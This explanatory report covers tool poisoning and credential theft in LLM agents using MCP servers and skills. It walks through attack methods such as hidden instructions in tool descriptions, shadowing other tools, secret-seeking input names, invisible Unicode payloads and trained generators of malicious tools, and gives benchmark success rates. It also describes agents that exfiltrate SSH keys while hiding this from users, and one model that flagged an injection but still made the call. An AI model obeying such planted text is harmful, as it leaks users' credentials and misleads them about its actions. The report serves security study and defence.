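# How Tools Poison Data and Steal Credentials in LLM Agent Systems

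## How an agent connects to its tools, its data and its credentials

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, query a database or send a message by itself. An LLM agent is a model together with ordinary software that runs it in a loop. The software runs the tools the model calls and feeds the results back to the model. A tool is a program with a name, a description, a list of inputs and code that runs when the model calls it.

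Connecting an agent to tools makes it useful but also exposes its user to attack. Text from tools goes straight to the model, and many tools run on the machine that holds the user's credentials (the passwords, API keys and access tokens that let whoever has them act on a service). An attacker who controls a tool, or only some text that a tool will fetch, may be able to plant false information where the agent will rely on it, or to steal the credentials.

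Suppose a developer is building a delivery-scheduling app with the help of an assistant on her laptop. The assistant has a file reader, which opens files on the laptop, and a web request tool, which fetches pages and sends data to web addresses. It saves decisions and preferences in a notes database and looks them up in later tasks. It also has a weather tool, written by a stranger, that the developer found in a public directory and installed on the laptop. The project folder contains a plain text settings file named .env, which includes the key to her company's cloud account.

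### One tool call, step by step

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, sets the format agents use to discover and call tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant chapter of the specification, uses a weather tool as its worked example.

Before the developer types anything, the assistant's software sends the weather program a request named tools/list. The program replies with an entry for each tool it offers. Its only entry contains the name get_weather, the description "Get current weather information for a location", and a schema, a machine-readable statement of the tool's inputs. The schema specifies one text input, a city name or zip code.

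The software collects such entries from every program it is connected to and puts them into the model's context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. According to *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they go into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. The programs' code is not included, so the model chooses tools based on their descriptions and cannot see what the programs do when they run.

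Now the developer asks about the weather in New York. The model produces text in a fixed format that names get_weather and gives "New York" as the location. Nothing has run yet. The software recognises the format, perhaps shows the developer the call and waits for her approval, and then sends the weather program a tools/call request with the name and the input. The program runs its code, which presumably queries a forecasting service but will do whatever its author wrote, and returns the text "72°F, partly cloudy". The software adds that text to the context and runs the model again. The model may then answer the developer or write another call, and on a long task these steps repeat many times.

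A tool's error messages return to the model the same way its results do. The specification recommends that software show them to the model so that it can correct its inputs and try again. This gives the tool's author another place to write into the context, besides the tool's description and results.

How much of this the user sees depends on the product. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and says that a human "should" always be able to deny a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so an assistant can follow the protocol and still look up the weather or read a file without asking for approval.

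### Hosts, clients and servers

The maintainers' guide, Model Context Protocol (2026), calls the assistant's software the host and a program that offers tools an MCP server. For each server, the host creates a component called a client, which maintains the connection to that server. Any program that offers tools over MCP counts as a server, wherever it runs. A local server runs on the user's own machine and exchanges messages with the host through the server process's standard input and output. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, usually serves many users and communicates over HTTP, the protocol of the web.

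Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" one another, and that the full history stays with the host. This rule works for messages, since the weather server receives only the words "New York" and not the surrounding discussion. But the descriptions and results of all the servers still enter a single context, where text from one server can influence what the model does with another. The rule also doesn't limit what a local server can access on the laptop, because the server is an ordinary program with whatever access the operating system allows it.

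A server's list of tools may also change over time. The name and version that a server reports for itself are unverified, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises against relying on them for security decisions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 revision removed protocol-level sessions between client and server, so accounts of MCP from before mid-2026 will describe sessions that no longer exist. A server that needs to keep information between calls now returns a handle, a short string that the model passes back as an input on the next call.

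### Skills

An agent can also gain abilities from a skill, an installable folder of plain-language instructions for one kind of task, which can also include scripts and other files such as reference documents. Anthropic developed the format and released it as an open standard in December 2025. According to Agent Skills, the format's official site, the only required file is SKILL.md, which holds the skill's name, description and instructions.

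Agents load a skill in stages. At startup, the agent loads only the skill's name and description into its context. When a task matches the description, the agent loads the full instructions, and while following them it may run scripts or open other files in the skill's folder. This saves context space because an agent can have many skills available while loading the full text of only a few.

An MCP tool's description is supposed to tell the model what the tool does, so hiding instructions there abuses the field. A skill, by contrast, consists of instructions, so a user who installs one is asking the agent to follow a stranger's text and often to run a stranger's code. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the skills specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified".

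Both formats have spread fast. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, counted more than 20,000 tools on mcp.so, one of several public directories, about a year after its launch, and more than 934,000 on skillsmp, a directory for skills, within months. These counts of listings show how much third-party material is available, but not how many people use it. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) judged that MCP's "rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model".

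### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Suppose the developer asks her assistant to summarise a web page about delivery routes, and the page contains a sentence telling AI assistants to do something else. She may never see that sentence. If the model acts on it, the attack is a successful prompt injection, in which a model obeys text from an outside party as if its user or developer had written it. When that text is in a tool's description or other metadata, the attack is usually called tool poisoning.

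Older systems had related faults, and engineers repaired several of them. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes how the telephone network once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar fault, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database code into, say, a form's surname field and a carelessly written program runs it. The remedy is the parameterised query, which ensures that the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction (Computer Weekly, *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*).

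Nobody has an equivalent for language models. The software turns the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's question and the fetched page into one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model predicts what comes next. Developers mark the parts with labels for who is speaking or delimiters around fetched text, and train models to give the parts different weight. But the marks are tokens too, and training only makes a model more likely to respect them. MCP doesn't solve this problem, because it lets each application decide how to present a tool's output to the model.

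*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that current models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* quotes the NCSC author as seeing "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was. That forecast is less certain than the description of how models work. Better training can make a model follow planted text less often, whereas a parameterised query makes it impossible for a database to treat the data it is given as instructions.

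### Where the credentials sit

An agent that acts for its user needs credentials, which are mostly stored on the user's own disk. Hu and colleagues note that developers commonly keep them in a .env file, as in the example. Programs load this plain-text file when they start, and any program running under the developer's account can normally open it.

Credentials are also commonly kept in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a program at launch. The contents of a .env file are often loaded into them. Under the MCP specification, local servers should take their credentials from the environment, while HTTP servers should follow the specification's authorization framework. A program normally passes its environment to the programs it starts, so unless the host removes unneeded variables, a local weather server can receive the cloud key along with the variables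 it needs for the forecast.

The host's configuration file records which servers to start and how, and users often write a server's key directly into it. The home folder of a developer's laptop also tends to hold other secrets, including private keys for SSH, a standard way of logging in to remote machines.

Remote services increasingly use OAuth. The user logs in once through the browser, and the service issues an access token that the application sends with later requests. The application stores the token in memory, in a file or in the operating system's credential store. The token's scope determines how much a thief could do with it.

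An agent's context can contain a less obvious kind of credential. If a server does not require callers to authenticate, the handles it issues to track things like shopping carts act as credentials, because anyone who presents a cart's handle can use that cart.

The model doesn't normally need to see the cloud key, because code reads it from the .env file and attaches it to a request. But the file reader can open .env like any other file. If it does, the key enters the model's context, and the model can copy it into another tool's inputs.

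### What a tool's code can reach

A local tool usually inherits the file access of the agent that runs it, but it receives the user's prompt only if the model passes it along as an input. Hu and colleagues base their account of malicious tools on this asymmetry. The weather tool receives "New York" but not the developer's reason for asking. While it runs, it can open .env, as well as the files behind the notes database if they are on the laptop.

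Under the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, hosts should warn users that servers run with the same privileges as the client. The guidance also recommends a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Where a host provides one, a local tool loses much of the advantage that its access would otherwise give it.

For a remote tool the position is different again, since its code runs on another machine and has no access to the laptop's disk.

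| | The developer's request | The key in .env |
|---|---|---|
| Code of a local tool | Only what the model passes as an input | Usually within reach, unless a sandbox blocks it |
| Code of a remote tool | Only what the model passes as an input | Out of reach, unless the model sends it |
| The model | In the context | Only through a tool, such as the file reader |

An attacker who writes a local tool can use the tool's own code to steal the key, without involving the model. An attacker who controls only a remote tool or a web page has to get the model to fetch the key and send it to them.

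### Three ways in, and two kinds of harm

A tool is malicious if its author intended harm from the start. The stranger who wrote the weather tool may have built it to copy .env files, with a working forecast as cover.

The weather tool can also be compromised after the developer adopts it. It may work safely for months until someone alters it or takes it over. Her decision to trust it was reasonable at the time, but the tool is no longer safe.

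An attack can also succeed when every tool works as advertised. The planted sentence on the delivery-routes page leads the model to read .env with the file reader and send the contents away with the web request tool. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its legitimate authority has tricked it into using that authority.

Attacks can combine these. A malicious weather tool may contain clean code but attack through its description, which steers the model towards the file reader.

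One of the harms is data poisoning, which here means putting false or hostile content into an agent's context, memory, knowledge base or records. How long the harm lasts depends on where the content ends up. A false forecast in the context may do no damage beyond the current task. If the assistant saves it to the notes database, it will come back in later tasks with no record of its source. If the assistant writes it into the company's delivery schedule, people who have never used the assistant will act on it. Hu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for hostile records that a tool inserts into the agent's memory or knowledge base.

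The phrase has an older meaning in machine learning, where it refers to corrupting the examples a model learns from. That attack changes the model and can affect everyone who uses it. The poisoning described here does not change the model. Deleting the false note removes it from the database, provided that someone finds it and nothing else has copied it in the meantime.

The other harm is credential theft. A malicious tool generally exfiltrates the credentials, meaning it sends them to a destination the attacker controls, but it can also misuse a key immediately, for instance by running up charges on the developer's cloud account. Unlike other stolen data, a stolen key gives the attacker continued access until the developer revokes it, even without the laptop or the assistant and even after the malicious tool is removed.

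## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

A model chooses and uses tools by reading their descriptions, so whoever writes a description can try to slip instructions into it. In *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs named this a "tool poisoning attack" and showed how much an attacker could gain from it in two experiments with Cursor, a popular coding agent.

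### The calculator demonstration

The first experiment used a malicious server with a tool whose code only added two numbers. The tool also had a third input that addition doesn't need, a text field called "sidenote". The tool's description began with a statement that it adds two numbers, followed by a block of instructions for the model.

When Cursor connected to the server, it loaded the whole description into the model's context. According to the instructions, the tool would work only if the model first read two files and put their contents in the sidenote field. The files were Cursor's MCP configuration file, where users often keep the keys to their other servers, and the user's private SSH key. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the files, copied their contents into the field and called the tool. The call sent the stolen contents to the server, which receives whatever the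 model writes in a tool's inputs. The tool then did the addition as normal.

The instructions also directed the model not to mention the files and to discuss the mathematics of addition instead. Cursor prompted the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a short summary with the tool's name. Even the expanded view hid the SSH key, so the user approved what looked like ordinary addition.

A local server's code could have opened the SSH key without a poisoned description, but the description also works from a remote server and leaves nothing suspicious in the code. It also gives the attacker access to information that may exist only in the context, such as the conversation so far.

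Invariant, which develops security products for agents, published screenshots of successful attacks but did not report how many attempts failed. Although it called systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier susceptible, both experiments it described used Cursor. The experiments show that a tool description can take over a widely used agent, but they do not measure how often this happens.

### Why the poisoned tool need never run

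In the second experiment, Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending emails and a malicious server with another adding tool. According to the adding tool's description, its presence changed how the email tool worked, and every email now had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. That address belonged to the attacker. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, the agent sent the message to the attacker and did not mention the change.

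The user had not asked for a sum, and the attack did not require the adding tool to run. Invariant calls this shadowing. It works because the model reads all the tool descriptions together and cannot reliably tell that the author of a calculator tool should not be giving instructions about email.

The security firm Trail of Bits calls the wider problem "line jumping". The firm's *Jumping the line* explains that a hostile description enters the context as soon as the host connects to its server, so it can affect the model before the user approves any tool call. In the firm's example, a description falsely claimed that the user's computer ran an unusual operating system on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix actually gave every account on the machine permission to read and change the user's home folder. The applications that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop,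 followed the instruction when they used other tools.

This undermines two of MCP's protections. Requiring approval before each call doesn't prevent the harm a tool can do without being called. Keeping servers apart doesn't stop one from influencing another, because the model can follow an instruction from one server while using another server's tools. In the delivery-scheduling example, a poisoned weather tool could change how the assistant uses the file reader or the web request tool, even if the developer never asks about the weather during the session.

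A host that requires approval for every tool call will also require it for the harmful one, so Trail of Bits overstates the problem when it argues that malicious servers can "completely bypass" the approval step. But the user sees a trusted tool doing roughly what she requested, with a wrong address or an unfamiliar prefix in the inputs. People also tend to consult assistants about subjects in which they would not notice a subtle error, and many coding assistants let users turn off approval for commands.

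Refusing a tool call is not always safe either. *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* (Pearcy, 2025) describes a tool for adding numbers that included an instruction to create a file if the user declined to run the tool. When the user declined, Claude Desktop created the file using a different server's tool, without asking permission.

An attacker can also write an instruction that takes effect only when a particular phrase appears. In an example from Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), the model would send the entire conversation to the malicious server once the phrase "thank you" appeared. Until then, a user trying out the tool would see nothing unusual.

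### Explicit and implicit poisoning

The calculator attack works only if the agent calls the poisoned tool. Researchers call this explicit poisoning. In implicit poisoning, as in the email experiment, the agent never calls the poisoned tool, but that tool's description leads it to misuse a legitimate one. A monitor that checks for calls to suspicious tools will find nothing, because the agent calls only tools the user trusts.

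*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of implicit attacks. In its example, a user asks the agent to read a file, but a poisoned description leads the agent to call a file-writing tool instead and alter an SSH key. The attacker first picks two tools from a legitimate server, the one that the user's request would normally trigger and a more powerful one to misuse. One language model then drafts descriptions for the poisoned tool. A second model simulates the victim's agent on sample requests, and a third checks whether each draft looks malicious. The first model uses both results to revise its drafts over a few rounds.

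The researchers tested the results on 548 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark built from the tools of 45 real MCP servers. An attack succeeded if the agent called the powerful tool and failed if the agent used the right tool, called the poisoned tool itself, refused or did something else.

The automated method's highest success rate was 84.2%, against GPT-3.5-turbo, where the benchmark's hand-written descriptions reached 48.2%. GPT-3.5-turbo is several years old, so that figure is a poor guide to current agents. The method's lowest rate was 7.4%, against the small model Qwen3-8b with its reasoning mode off. Against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat the hand-written descriptions by less than two percentage points. Li and colleagues ran each test only once, so gaps that small may be chance. The automated descriptions were generally harder for detection tools to recognise than the hand-written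 ones.

A practical limit of implicit poisoning is that the attacker has to guess which legitimate server the victim uses, since the description refers to that server's tools. This is not hard for popular servers, such as those for email or code repositories.

### Text in the input definitions

An attacker can also hide text in the tool's schema, which lists each input's name, its type, whether it is required and, often, what to put in it.

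Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, tried four places in the schema of an adding tool, again with Cursor:

| Where the attacker's text was | What happened |
|---|---|
| The type of an input | Cursor rejected the tool's schema as invalid |
| The list of mandatory inputs | The model tried to comply, but Cursor blocked the call |
| An extra field that the tool's code did not define | The model followed the instruction |
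| The name of an input | The model followed the name alone |

The last test contained no instruction. The description said only that the tool adds two numbers, but one input's name indicated that it held the contents of an SSH key file. The model read the file and put its contents in the input.

Input names can influence what data the model looks for because the model has to supply a value for each input and relies mainly on the schema to determine what belongs there. It looks for a place when an input is named "location", and it may likewise look for a secret when the name describes one. Someone searching the schema for suspicious commands would find little.

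Pearcy, a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer, used the same weakness to extract text from the context. Pearcy gave Claude Desktop, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a tool for adding numbers, with extra inputs named after the information to be extracted. The model filled them in with the conversation history, the system prompt and a list of tools from all the connected servers. It also supplied the inputs and results of earlier calls to other servers' tools, which could include data such as customer records or the contents of settings files. One more line in the tool's code sent what it received to an outside web address.

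Pearcy reported no success rate and noted that responses varied between attempts. The weakness also extended beyond Claude. In *Beyond MCP Expanding Agentic Function Parameter Abuse*, McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025) extracted system prompts and other sensitive information in tests that covered models from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps, and the Cursor editor.

An attacker may also want to change an input that the tool needs. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subverting Tool Arguments* that altering the description is enough to put the attacker's value into an otherwise normal call, so a request to summarise a report could open an SSH key instead.

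### Winning selection over rival tools

Some attacks work only if the agent runs the poisoned tool. The user may have several tools that can do the same job, so an attacker can write the poisoned tool's name and description to make the model as likely as possible to choose it.

An attacker benefits when the model selects their tool, even without a hidden instruction in the description. The attacker's code runs, receives the inputs the model meant for an honest tool, and writes the result. *A2M* (2026) describes an attack in which the tool's name and description lead the model to call it, and the result contains instructions that hijack the agent.

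This variant is also the hardest to define as abuse, because honest developers want agents to pick their tools too and may describe them as the best or most complete available. A weather tool whose description exaggerates its accuracy might be a trap or just marketing, and a reader can't tell which from the text.

### ContextLeak

Even after an agent selects a tool, the tool receives only what the model passes to it. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to overcome that limit with a tool name and description that make the agent both select the tool and copy its own context into the tool's inputs. Ordinary code can then forward that text to the attacker.

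The attacker in the study cannot see the victim's prompt, conversation or other tools, and does not need to know which model the victim's agent uses. But the attacker can run a copy of the agent and watch how it responds to different tool descriptions. This is realistic because anyone can install the same products as the victim.

Jia and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen-3-8B, to write the malicious tool names and descriptions. They first made 800 simulated users from a public collection of tool-use tasks in ten fields, such as email, finance and travel. Each user had a request, three rounds of earlier conversation and three to five harmless tools. The attack model generated a tool, the researchers added it to a simulated user's list, and a copy of the agent chose which tool to call and what inputs to give it.

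The attack model received no reward if the agent ignored the proposed tool. If the agent selected it, the reward was one point, plus up to one more depending on how closely the inputs matched the context. The model improved through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce well-rewarded outputs, over 300 rounds of 512 proposals each. The researchers also had a language model summarise why individual proposals had worked or failed, and fed some of those summaries back as guidance. This helped modestly, raising the selection rate for user requests from 88% to 92%.

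They then tested the trained model's tools on 200 new simulated users from the same ten fields:

| What the attacker wanted | How often the agent selected the tool | How much it handed over when it did |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 92% | Similarity of 0.99 to the original |
| The conversation history | 89% | Similarity of 0.85 to the original |
| The list of installed tools | 86% | 65% of the tool names, on average |

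The similarity score measures how much editing would turn one text into the other, with 1 meaning that they are identical.

Comparison with earlier attacks suggests that getting a tool selected and getting the agent to disclose data are separate problems. ToolHijacker, designed only to get a tool selected, succeeded in 69% of the tests that targeted the tool list. But when it succeeded, the agent disclosed just 29% of the tool names. The gap was smaller for the user's request, where ToolHijacker scored 0.74. A request is often short and relevant to the tool, so much of it may end up in the tool's inputs anyway. ContextLeak improves on earlier attacks mainly by extracting material that the tool has no reason to receive.

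The attack also worked on six models not used in training, including GPT-5.1, though agents selected the malicious tool less often, in 56% to 85% of tests. It worked on users from other fields and from a second dataset as well. The attack gradually became less effective as the number of honest tools grew.

The most informative test used a real product, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jia and colleagues trained the attack against a different open model, then gave Claude Code 20 tools, one of them malicious. Claude Code selected the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases, and in those cases it leaked most of the targeted text, with a similarity of 0.77. The drop from around 90% to 22% could come from the stronger model, the product around it or the larger choice of tools, and the test does not separate these. Even at 22%, the attack would be a serious problem for anyone who used the agent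 daily.

Existing defences did poorly. Four detectors that examined tool names and descriptions missed at least 97% of the malicious tools. Two versions of a Llama model trained to resist prompt injection selected malicious tools much less often than the original model, but they also became somewhat worse at choosing and using legitimate tools. A third version kept more of its ability but gained almost no protection.

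Data can leak through a tool's input fields because the model legitimately uses them to send information to the server. Under MCP, the full conversation stays with the host, but the host must send the inputs to make a request, and a free-text input can hold almost anything. Encrypting the agent's files or restricting access to them does not help, because the malicious tool never opens a file. A host could inspect the inputs for private material, but a strict filter would also block legitimate requests, since a translation tool needs the user's text and an email tool may need much of the conversation.

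Jia and colleagues measured the theft of requests, conversations and tool lists, but not credentials. A conversation can still contain credentials if the developer pasted in a key, perhaps while fixing an unrelated bug. Keys in other tools' results were mostly safe from this version of the attack, because the agent usually called the malicious tool first and then called no other tools.

### What an approval screen leaves out

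Human approval would probably catch many of these attacks if users saw the same text that the model receives. Someone who read the calculator's full description, for example, would probably not install it. But the host may shorten a description or omit parts of it on the approval screen. Similarly, when the host requests approval for a particular call, it may show the tool's name but not the inputs, as Cursor did.

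Showing the whole description does not necessarily solve this. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) examines text made of characters that standard fonts do not draw. A person sees no trace of the text, not even a blank space or an error symbol. The model still receives all of it because it processes the character codes.

Rashidi built a malicious server and a client that exchanged real MCP messages, and tried eight ways of delivering hostile text, including instructions in a tool's description, a request for credentials in the description of an input, a dangerous default setting and a tool with the same name as a trusted one. All eight reached the text that a host would give to the model. Only the method that used invisible characters was hidden in the approval view, and it also got past a simple keyword filter. The other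 seven used visible text, but a user who read the approval screen carefully would still not have caught them all, because one changed a description after the user had approved it and another arrived in an error message during a call.

The results were the same with three different software libraries for building MCP servers. Rashidi takes this as evidence that the weakness lies in the protocol and not in one library's code. That is partly reasonable, because MCP does not require the display to match what the model receives. But two of the libraries come from the same official toolkit, and the attacker controls the server whichever library it uses. Whether a user sees the hidden text depends on the host, which Rashidi represented with a simulated approval view that removed invisible characters. The study did not test commercial products, some of which may display a warning or strip the characters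 out.

The study also did not measure whether any model obeys instructions in this form, but other evidence suggests that some can at least read them. Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a post on a security research blog, notes that Claude handles such characters easily and that the interface does not show them, even when a cautious user inspects a tool. In a related trick for agents that run in a terminal, Trail of Bits used display codes to hide parts of a description from the user.

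Rashidi proposes that hosts show exactly what the model will receive, with a visible mark for any character they cannot display, or else reject the text. This would expose hidden characters, but users could still click "allow" without reading 20 long descriptions. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that MCP label descriptions meant for people separately from instructions meant for models, so that hosts can treat them differently. But an honest description has to both inform people and instruct the model, and a malicious author can mislabel the text. Even a complete and accurate approval screen covers only the description the server supplied at the time, and MCP does not require hosts to ask for approval again if the description changes.

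## How often agents obey poisoned tools

Researchers measure how often agents obey poisoned tools by running many attacks against many models and reporting the attack success rate, the share of scored test runs in which the attack works. Published rates for single models range from under 1% to nearly 100%. The models differ greatly, but so do the tests, including their criteria for success.

### The 2025 baseline

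Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of how often agents obey poisoned tools, using the *MCPTox* benchmark, which the tests of MCP-ITP later drew on. With help from language models, they wrote 1,348 test cases around 353 tools from 45 real servers. Each case paired an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool, which the agent saw alongside the server's real ones. They tested 20 agents, counting the same model with reasoning mode on and off as two.

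As in those later tests, an attack succeeded only if the agent called one of the real tools to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description. Wang and colleagues counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure because it is not stealthy, although calling a stranger's tool can also do harm. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures. The results measure only how often the models obeyed, because the researchers recorded the calls each model wrote but did not check what happened afterwards.

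The attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average, and in 72.8% against the most susceptible model, OpenAI's o1-mini. Few failed because the agent recognised the danger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases.

The most successful attacks altered one input of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. They succeeded in 46.7% of cases, while the two kinds that made the agent call a different tool succeeded in 36.7% and 26.7%. An attack's wording also had to suit its place in the context. Wang and colleagues took hostile instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that puts them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. Almost none worked against the small model Qwen3-8b.

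### A test that recorded what reached the attacker

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, written for a security workshop in November 2026, Farooq Shaikh and Biagio Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace ran the tools and watched for stolen data. They tested 18 models in 11 frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents, and through OpenAI's programming interface with no framework. They ran 45 attack scenarios on each model in each of these 12 set-ups, for a total of 9,720 tests over three days in July 2026.

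In each test, the agent received a harmless request and connected to two MCP servers. The benign server had five tools for reading, writing and listing files and for fetching and sending web data. The malicious server offered the poisoned tool. The agent's working folder contained a planted secret. A separate web server acted as the attacker's collection point and logged every request it received.

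Some tests hit errors or could not run in a particular framework, which left 9,215 with a score. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of them, or 22.9%. That figure combines three strengths of evidence:

| What happened | Tests | Share of successes | Share of scored tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planted secret reached the logging server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached the logging server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
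| The agent made a hostile tool call, but nothing reached the logging server | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

Only 2.8% of the scored tests ended in a verified theft, but the true rate may be higher. In 1,067 of the 1,371 tests in the last row, the agent put the attacker's address into a call to a tool on the malicious server. These tools were stubs that recorded the call and returned a canned reply but sent nothing, so no request could reach the logging server. A real attacker running the malicious server would receive whatever the call contained. If all 1,067 calls had carried the secret, thefts would come to about 14% of scored tests. In another 290 tests the agent read a planted file without sending it anywhere, and in the remaining 14 it called a tool that the scenario had forbidden.

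When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the whole experiment, the overall rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of the individual tests had the same outcome. They also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

It is less clear how well the rate would predict real attacks. The scenarios build on published techniques, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training, in which case a low score partly reflects familiarity. Every model faced the same texts, and each test consisted of a single request, with no revision after a failed attack. An attacker who revises failed attacks, as the automated method in MCP-ITP does, could do better. But the user in every test had already connected the malicious server, so the 22.9% rate doesn't measure how many users ever encounter one.

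### Which models obeyed

The choice of model made by far the largest difference. The table gives the attack success rate for each one, across all set-ups and scenarios:

| Developer | Models and rates |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 0.4%; Claude Opus 4.8, 1.5%; Claude Sonnet 5, 1.9%; Claude Haiku 4.5, 12.5%; Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.5% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1, 3.6%; DeepSeek-V3.2, 44.0% |
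| Google | Gemma 3 27B, 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B, 38.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B, 34.3%; Mistral Large 3, 43.7% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5, 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout, 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick, 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B, 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro, 49.7% |

Claude Fable 5 obeyed the poisoned description in two of 465 scored tests. That count excludes tests in which the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model produced anything. Claude Opus 4.8 obeyed in eight of 530 tests and explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Agents in the 2025 benchmark had almost never refused this way.

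In four of the ten tests that Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the hostile call. A user who reads such a warning may assume that the agent has stopped, when it has already made the call. The most susceptible models, including Nova Pro, gave no sign of noticing anything wrong.

Some agents may have low rates only because they seldom manage to call tools. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each agent did its task without an attack, so their tests can't rule this out. Trouble calling tools might explain why DeepSeek-R1 obeyed in 3.6% of their tests but in 70.9% of the MCPTox cases.

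### Whether capability makes agents easier to fool

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible to poisoned tools. A poisoned description contains instructions that require tool calls, so a model that is good at following instructions and calling tools should also be good at carrying out the attack. A weak model may be safe only because it fails to complete the steps.

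The strongest evidence is that reasoning makes models more susceptible. Qwen3-8b obeyed in 41.8% of cases with its reasoning mode on and 14.0% with it off, and the three larger Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. The evidence that larger models are more susceptible is weaker. Qwen3-32b was more susceptible than Qwen3-8b, but Qwen3-14b was less susceptible than the 8b model, and the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, was less susceptible than the 32b model.

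Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a broader set of attacks in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their benchmark has 2,000 test cases covering 12 types of attack. The agents ran real tools, and the researchers judged success mainly by inspecting the workspace afterwards, for example by checking whether a phone number in a file had changed. Across ten models, the attacks succeeded in 40.35% of cases on average.

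DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the most user tasks in that benchmark, 86%, and also had the highest attack success rate, 61%. Zhang and colleagues call the general pattern an "inverse scaling law". But GPT-5 completed 84% of user tasks with an attack success rate of 37%, which was below the average. The larger of the two Qwen3 models also had a much lower attack success rate than the smaller one, 27% compared with 47%.

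In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same argument, which they call the "Paradox of Capability". They ran 32 attacks five times each against eight models and confirmed successes by checking a sandbox for traces such as new files or server logs. GPT-4o obeyed in nearly every run, and even the least susceptible model, Qwen3 32B, obeyed in 72% of runs. All eight models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

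In the newer results from Shaikh and Montaruli, the trend across model generations differed by company. Anthropic's three newest models each obeyed in less than 2% of tests, while the two from the previous generation obeyed in 12.5% and 14.5%. Mistral's rate doubled from Mistral Large 2 to its successor, and Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, was more susceptible than the 14-billion-parameter Ministral. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to how much each company invests in safety training. That would explain both trends, but they did not test it, and companies mostly do not publish their training practices.

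*Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) separated the effect of model size from that of training for tool use. The study compared ten open models of comparable sizes, five of which their developers advertise as built for agents. Each model received the same hostile text both in the user's message and in something a tool supplied, with the same tools available in each case. Size had almost no effect. The general-purpose models obeyed the text 36 percentage points less often when it came from a tool than when it came from the user, while the agent-trained models obeyed it only 12 points less often.

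The general-purpose and agent-trained models both obeyed text from tools in 41% to 42% of cases. When the same text came from a user, the general-purpose models obeyed it in 78% of cases and the agent-trained models in 53%. Agent training therefore made models treat the two sources more alike, but it did not make them obey poisoned tools more often. The smaller gap may not mean that training a model to use tools also teaches it to trust them.

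Newer models seem better at resisting some misleading descriptions. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two older models with three newer ones on WebMCP, a proposed standard by which web pages offer tools to agents. In one test of misleading wording, the attack's average success rate fell from 35% with the older models to 17% with the newer ones, though in others it did not fall. Attacks on the way WebMCP registers tools still succeeded in 94% to 100% of tests with the newer models. Even a model that distrusts suspicious wording may have no way to tell that a page has swapped one tool for another.

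### Which attacks worked

Parameter-binding attacks, which target the values that the model puts into a tool's inputs, were the most successful type that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, working in 51.9% of scored tests. Direct instructions in metadata, which accounted for 26 of the 45 scenarios, worked in 27.2%. Confused-deputy attacks worked in 25.7%, and memory-poisoning attacks in 11.5%. Every test was a single exchange, so the memory-poisoning figure does not show how often a planted note would mislead an agent weeks later.

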